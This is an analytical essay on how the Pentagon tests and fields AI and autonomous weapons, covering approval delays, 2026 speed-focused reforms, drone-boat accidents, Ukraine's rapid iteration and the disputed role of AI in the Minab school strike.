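Evaluation and security approval take up nearly all the remaining time for a commercial language model, because the vendor has already built it and the contract may already exist. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, Courtney (2026) reports that getting an authority to operate routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force, compared with the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models.

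If a vendor releases a better model every four months and approval takes three months, users have the newest model for one month in every four. If approval takes six months, they never have the newest model.

A single team that needs six months for each approval falls further behind. It approves the January model in July, then starts on the May model, the newest available. It approves that model the following January, when the model is eight months old, and has to skip the September model. On this cycle, users work with models that are six to 14 months old, and ten months old on average.

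With a second team, the army could start on every model as soon as it came out. Users would then have models between six and ten months old, with an average of eight. Adding more teams would not help, because each approval would still take six months. If approval took one month, the average age would fall to three months.

Dropping the tests of the model's accuracy might not save time either. If the tests take one month and run alongside a security approval that takes six, the army would lose the evidence from the tests without receiving the model any sooner.

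One system can also need several approvals. According to Courtney, an AI system that the Army has approved for its office network needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it in the field. If each assessment took four months and officials did them one after the other, the vendor would release two more models in the meantime. The services also don't have to accept each other's test evidence. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force model that predicts engine faults for use on ships' turbines, its testers would repeat the whole evaluation, even though the differences between ships and aircraft would make only some new tests necessary.

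How much users lose by waiting for a new model depends on what it adds. A delay matters little if the model is no better than the old one at sorting supply requests, but it matters a lot if the model repairs a security flaw that an enemy has found.

It is also unclear how much approval a new version needs. To examine this, Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, took two invented programmes through the planning phase of the software pathway. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, and the other was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each, they asked whether official guidance was clear enough for the programme office to know what to do about data, testing, cyber security, later updates and human oversight.

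The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting system, it was rated explicit on testing but only partial on the other four areas. Even on testing, an office had to find the AI-specific advice in supplementary documents. The guidance also lacked clear triggers for retraining a model or authorising it again. One office could therefore put every retrained model through a new six-month approval, while another treated the same change as a routine update. The first might waste those six months, and the second might field a model whose behaviour nobody had rechecked.

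Lugo and Davis judged guidance, not schedules, so they can't say how many months of delay the gaps cause. One of them, who has experience of defence purchasing, did all the rating, and another expert might have drawn the line between "explicit" and "partial" elsewhere. The missing triggers matter most for systems that change often, because an office has to make the same unclear decision at every update.

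### What secret schedules hide

GAO's yearly averages exclude classified programmes, which account for a substantial part of military spending. The test office also left a few classified cases out of its 2014 study. Classified programmes could be faster than public ones, because fewer officials can see them and object, or slower, because few people have the necessary clearances.

The public sees even less about AI purchases. GAO selected its four Pentagon purchases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, and the Pentagon, unlike most agencies, does not have to publish an AI inventory. The public therefore cannot check whether those four purchases took an unusually long or short time.

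Secret test results make even a known schedule hard to interpret. If the Pentagon announced that it had postponed a drone's operational test by a year, outsiders would not know whether the drone was waiting for a test range or its engineers were repairing a serious fault. They therefore could not tell whether more range time would shorten the delay.

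## Faster routes to fielding and what they give up

Officials can speed up a programme by cutting waiting time, which has little downside, or by removing checks, which leaves them knowing less about what they field. The Pentagon's recent reforms do both, often in the same document.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy that told his department to treat military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). It orders officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, authorities to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The order probably counts the testing rules themselves as blockers, not just obstacles that slow testing down, because the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

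The strategy created a monthly Barrier Removal Board under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, with authority to waive any requirement not set by law. A large missile programme is still required by statute to get the operational test office's approval of its test plan and a report from that office before full production. Manual 5000.101, which covers hidden test sets and attacks on machine learning, is only Pentagon policy, so the board could presumably waive it. Most test requirements for a cheap drone on the middle tier also come from policy. The board therefore has the most power over programmes that already have the least independent oversight. Directive 3000.09 is also policy but has its own waiver procedure under the Deputy Secretary, and the strategy doesn't specify which procedure would apply.

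The Pentagon's strategy requires its AI office to arrange with vendors a delivery pace that "enables" the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes that pace a main criterion in choosing vendors. The rule is looser than most accounts suggest, because it doesn't order the office to deploy every model or to skip a particular test. But it sets a deadline without a minimum amount of testing, so testers get whatever days remain after security approval and installation.

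A critic in Inkstick objects that the strategy measures success by adoption rate rather than reliability. This is slightly overstated, because the strategy also asks for measures of "mission impact". But it sets no minimum accuracy, and a widely used tool can still be wrong often.

Most of the known results concern use. Stanley (2026) told Congress that the number of users had grown fourfold and daily AI data consumption eightfold. Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon removed barriers that should have gone long ago, though they don't name a rule that the board waived. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team drawn from several offices and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for AI oversight. By mid-August the deadlines for all three had passed,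 and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon had already tried to field autonomous weapons faster by giving them money and senior attention. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 troops had received hundreds, according to press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or slow to build in quantity. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could coordinate drones from many companies. Earlier testing could have exposed the unreliable systems and the software problem before officials committed themselves, but it would not have sped up production.

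The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command, took over the work. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Senator Joni Ernst on the group's budget, which the Pentagon wants to raise from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in fiscal 2027, a more than 240-fold increase. Ernst, a Republican who chairs a Senate armed services subcommittee, warned that the Pentagon was joining AI targeting to these weapons faster than Directive 3000.09 allows for. The supply of test ranges and cleared testers can't grow nearly as fast as the proposed budget, so even a programme office that wants to test thoroughly may have nowhere to do it.

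On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon needs legislation for the command and aims to establish it by 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", which links front-line operators directly with engineers and entrepreneurs and moves decisions and money closer to the operators' units.

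Operators who can call the engineer will get a bad control screen fixed much sooner than those who have to file a report. The Spider munition was delayed for years because its developers learned too late that soldiers couldn't operate it. But Hegseth also wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". A command that chooses a drone, buys it and uses it in combat will have reasons to judge it favourably, as the armed services did before 1983. It is not yet public who would independently test the command's purchases. Congress can settle that in the legislation, which would be easier than doing so after the command has begun buying.

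### The counter-drone directive

Hegseth's five-page directive on counter-drone weapons, dated 28 September 2026, focuses on shortening the waits for radio-frequency permissions, safety reviews and authorities to operate (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A task force, JIATF 401, will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures so that bases don't repeat each other's work. The memo also calls for a single approval process across the Pentagon to cut the time needed to get an authority to operate from months to days or weeks for "tested, validated systems".

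That last condition matters because a quicker authority to operate may remove most of the remaining wait for a jammer that has already passed its tests. The target is ambitious, given that Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported getting an authorisation in under six months.

The memo also changes the incentives of the people who review requests. A corrected copy dated 5 November directs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Similarly, under the January strategy, anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data has to justify the refusal within seven days.

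Recording the risk of delay is sensible, because a base that waits six months for a jammer is exposed for six months and ordinary paperwork doesn't show it. But the new rule doesn't require a matching entry for the risk of acting too soon. Suppose a safety official is unsure whether a jammer will interfere with aircraft landing nearby. Under the rule, asking for another week of trials adds a risk to the file and approving the jammer at once does not, so an official who wants a clean record will approve it. The Pentagon could correct this by recording both risks and later comparing them with what happened.

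### Accidents in the drone-boat trials

The US Navy has been rushing to test uncrewed speedboats, partly because Ukraine used such boats to sink Russian warships. In August 2025 Reuters reported on two accidents that summer. In July a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Some weeks earlier, another drone boat suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat that was towing it and throwing the support boat's captain into the sea. He was rescued.

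Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. The Pentagon's innovation unit paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

These accidents, which critics of fast fielding often cite, happened during tests, and tests exist to find such faults. It is much better for a boat to accelerate unexpectedly off California than beside a destroyer in wartime. A stronger criticism is that the team could have tested the boat's controls in a laboratory first, by connecting them to the outside software, cutting the link in the middle of a command and watching what the engine did. It could then have fixed any fault this revealed before putting anyone at risk in the water. The accidents damaged the Navy's boats, led to a paused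 contract and took up time, so skipping that kind of step doesn't necessarily make a programme faster.

The first AI dogfights are a milder example of the risks of moving too quickly from one kind of test to the next. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security said in 2025 that the software's most exciting new behaviours in simulation were the ones that made test pilots switch it off in a real jet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The Air Force says its safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights, so Wallin may have meant earlier flights. He concluded that developers should involve operators long before the operational test.

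### Ukraine's loop of use and correction

Ukraine does much of its testing in combat. A crew flies a drone, tells the manufacturer what went wrong and may get a corrected version within days or weeks. That speed matters more than polishing any one version. Suppose each version works for eight weeks before Russian forces learn to jam it. Crews have a working drone 80% of the time if engineers take two weeks to deliver a fix, but only 24% of the time if they take 26 weeks, however carefully testers examined each version.

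Even simple automation can bring large gains. Kateryna Bondar reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that software which steers drones through the last stretch of their flight raises the share that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The operator has already picked the target, and the software only has to follow it when jamming cuts the link. An army that delayed fielding for two years to establish whether the figure was 70% or 80% would give up most of the benefit.

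Ukrainian manufacturers are more careful about letting software pick the target. Those who spoke to Air Force Times leave the decision to strike with an operator. One of them, Matviyuk, said automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. So although people cite the war in Ukraine most often as an example of fielding autonomy quickly, it has mostly sped up the fielding of guidance systems. In the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a speaker said the state of the art in Ukraine was one operator controlling five to ten drones, and knew of no true AI-enabled swarm anywhere.

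A force at peace can copy the short path between crew and engineer by buying in small batches, writing contracts that let it change the software, and training its own units to test updates. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, has suggested a qualification for testing updates, with a badge like the one Top Gun graduates wear, because a unit in combat can't send every update back to a central test site.

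A peacetime test range cannot reproduce a real enemy, because it includes only the jamming and camouflage its staff have thought of. Ukrainian crews encounter new kinds in combat. A range may also run 15 trials a day, while a busy front produces hundreds of flights. Those flights are weaker evidence than their number suggests, since a drone that loses its video link leaves no record of whether it hit a truck, a decoy or a car.

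Storing drones can delay the discovery of faults. If a Ukrainian brigade receives 50 faulty drones, its crews may find the fault within a week, and the next batch can be improved. A peacetime army that buys 10,000 and puts them in a warehouse might not discover the same fault until its first battle, when all 10,000 have it. But a month of extra testing does that army far less harm than it would do Ukraine, because nobody is attacking it.

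### What is known of Russia

Russia appears to use a similar loop, but outsiders know of it mainly from wreckage and intelligence reports. Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA official, told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that Russia builds Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones and adds AI to improve their guidance and targeting. She said reports that Russia is now supplying improved versions to Iran were credible. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself.

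These reports describe the drones' components but contain little evidence of how often the drones hit the right target. Ukraine's intelligence service also has an interest in stressing the danger. Russia publishes no test results that would allow a comparison, so the claim that it gains speed by skipping tests is plausible but unproven. A government that accepts high civilian casualties can also gain speed by tolerating error rates that would make a weapon unlawful for others to use.

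### British and NATO rules

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI from first idea to retirement, calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, and requires each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. British safety rules also rely on the safety case, a kind of assurance case. This suits software that changes often, because engineers can identify which part of the argument an update affects. But a safety case depends on somebody reading the argument critically, which didn't happen with the Nimrod aircraft.

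Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 also set targets for faster contracting: three months for contracts that use new commercial technology, one year for upgrades and two years for major platforms. Because these targets apply to contracting, Britain could meet them without changing its testing.

NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI require "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within those use cases throughout a system's life. Members apply the principles through their own national procedures, so two allies can both comply and still hold very different evidence. In 2025 NATO acquired a version of Maven Smart System only six months after setting out the requirement. A headquarters that buys a product already in American use can save time by reusing American test results, if the United States has results and is willing to share them.

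### The school at Minab

The use of AI in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, has become the main test of fast fielding. The case critics cite most is from the campaign's first day, 28 February 2026, when two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Other counts are higher.

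The Pentagon has not published its findings, so even the best-supported facts come from officials who spoke to reporters. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry found American forces were likely responsible. In March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school had once been part of the military base next to it.

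Later reports explain how the old entry survived. An analyst noted in 2019 that the building was a school, but the note was stored in a tool with no link to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account that the targeting platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

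In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime and called the failure to update the database worse than negligence. The State Department does not consider the report credible. The mission's reasoning about the database would hold whether or not AI was involved.

AI's role is much less certain. Bloomberg reported in September and October that the unpublished Pentagon review lists overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI, which makes one contributing cause look like the whole explanation. Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had blamed human analysts and old target lists. Shanahan also doubted that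 AI was the root cause, but told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that this was instinct from 36 years in uniform and he had few facts. Kane and Chaudhry reached a similar view in August, before Bloomberg's reports.

These accounts can all be true. AI may not have mistaken the school for a barracks, but officers may still have relied on a fast targeting system for checks that analysts used to make. A benchmark of the model's accuracy would not have found that fault, but testers could have looked for it by planting outdated entries in the database during an exercise and counting how many reached the approved list.

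Critics go further and infer that AI chose the school, or that the pace of the campaign caused the error. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports the broader claim that overreliance on AI led to targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths. No published inquiry has established that Claude or Maven nominated this target. Shanahan thinks it was a deliberate target that planners had listed in advance, not one that software found during the fighting.

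The time available to review each target depends as much on the number of reviewers as on the speed of the software. The argument from pace is reasonable but often too simple. Some critics assume that a thousand targets in 24 hours leaves 86 seconds to review each one, which would be true if a single officer checked them in turn. Fifty reviewers working in parallel around the clock could spend 72 minutes on each target, or about 14 minutes at the 5,000 targets a day that Project Maven now says it can support. However, the Pentagon had been reducing the staff who specialise in civilian harm. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), Central Command's team reportedly fell from more than ten people to one, and a support centre from more than 30 to seven.

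Some civilian deaths in the campaign appear to have been caused by weapons missing their targets, which a better target list would not have prevented. The same letter cites reporting that five people died at a wedding in Kuhestak in September when one of six American weapons missed a nearby communications site.

The best evidence about AI's role is still not public. Central Command received independent findings in April, according to Egypt Independent, and its commander promised an unclassified version of the report in May, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the November elections. There is no public sign that it has been released since. Until it is, neither side can properly use Minab as proof about AI.

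### Whether moving too slowly is the greater risk

Hegseth argues that the risk of moving too slowly exceeds the risk of fielding AI that is imperfectly aligned with what its users want. Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, quotes him telling senators in April that "we absolutely have to stay ahead". One argument for speed is that a weapon still in testing protects nobody, and accident reports don't count the soldiers who die because they lacked it. Another is that enemies adapt, so a system tested until it is perfect may be out of date before anyone uses it. Software can also be improved after delivery. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* adds that delay affects routine work too, since AI can already draft contracts in hours instead of weeks and predict maintenance problems.

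Ukraine's guided drones support the case for fielding weapons early, and so does the record of the Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war, despite their reputation. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly hit at least eight. The Army had sent Patriot to war after it missed key requirements in testing, and more people would probably have died if it had stayed at home. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same war, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen at least once, and the batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Kane and Chaudhry blame a largely automatic mode that led crews to trust the system without question. The Army could have deployed Patriot and restricted that mode, which would have made it only slightly less useful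 against ballistic missiles if crews still had time to react.

Replicator fits his argument less well. It had political backing and money, yet immature products and slow factories held it back. His argument is weakest where mistakes cannot be undone. If a drone misses a truck, the manufacturer can correct the fault before the next flight, but no later correction can reverse a strike on a school. Hegseth's memo treats "speed" as one thing across office software, jammers and targeting, although the harm an error can cause differs enormously among them.

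### Whether speed without testing invites disaster

Shanahan's criticism of haste is useful because he helped start the Pentagon's use of AI. He wants models updated within hours or days, and warns that a model nobody updates may be worse than no AI at all. But he objects to using a commercial model in combat before anyone independent has tested it on the job. He said the companies themselves recommend such an evaluation, and he was not convinced that it was happening. He fears that officers under pressure to "find more targets" may end up approving lists without really reading them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a related point to Congress in September.

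Kane and Chaudhry cite 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Air Force Times reports that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are two years old and the current system may be far better, but Kane and Chaudhry complain that nobody outside the programme can tell. Shanahan would have any new test fairly compare people alone, the machine alone, and both together. Humans with 84% accuracy also make many mistakes, and requiring machines to be perfect would sometimes keep the worse method in use.

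Their historical cases only partly support the claim that speed without testing invites disaster. As they acknowledge, Patriot had been tested for decades. They also cite +972 Magazine's investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly flagged 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants with an error rate of about 10%, while reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each. The Israeli military disputes parts of this. According to the magazine, officers had checked a sample, learned the error rate and used the system anyway. If so, testing had revealed the error rate, and the failure was the decision to accept that roughly 3,700 people would be wrongly flagged.

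They propose granting new models a provisional security approval quickly and monitoring them afterwards, while keeping a separate, independent evaluation of whether the model does its job. Such an evaluation could fit inside the 30-day target. If cleared experts spend ten minutes grading each of 500 answers for one type of task, the grading takes 83 hours, or about two weeks for one person. If eight vendors each release a model every month, that task needs four or five full-time experts, and ten such tasks need about 45. The experts also need secure rooms and must write their questions before the model arrives. The Pentagon could pay for this many times over with the funding increase it wants for autonomous weapons, but it could not hire and clear the people within 30 days of deciding it needs them.
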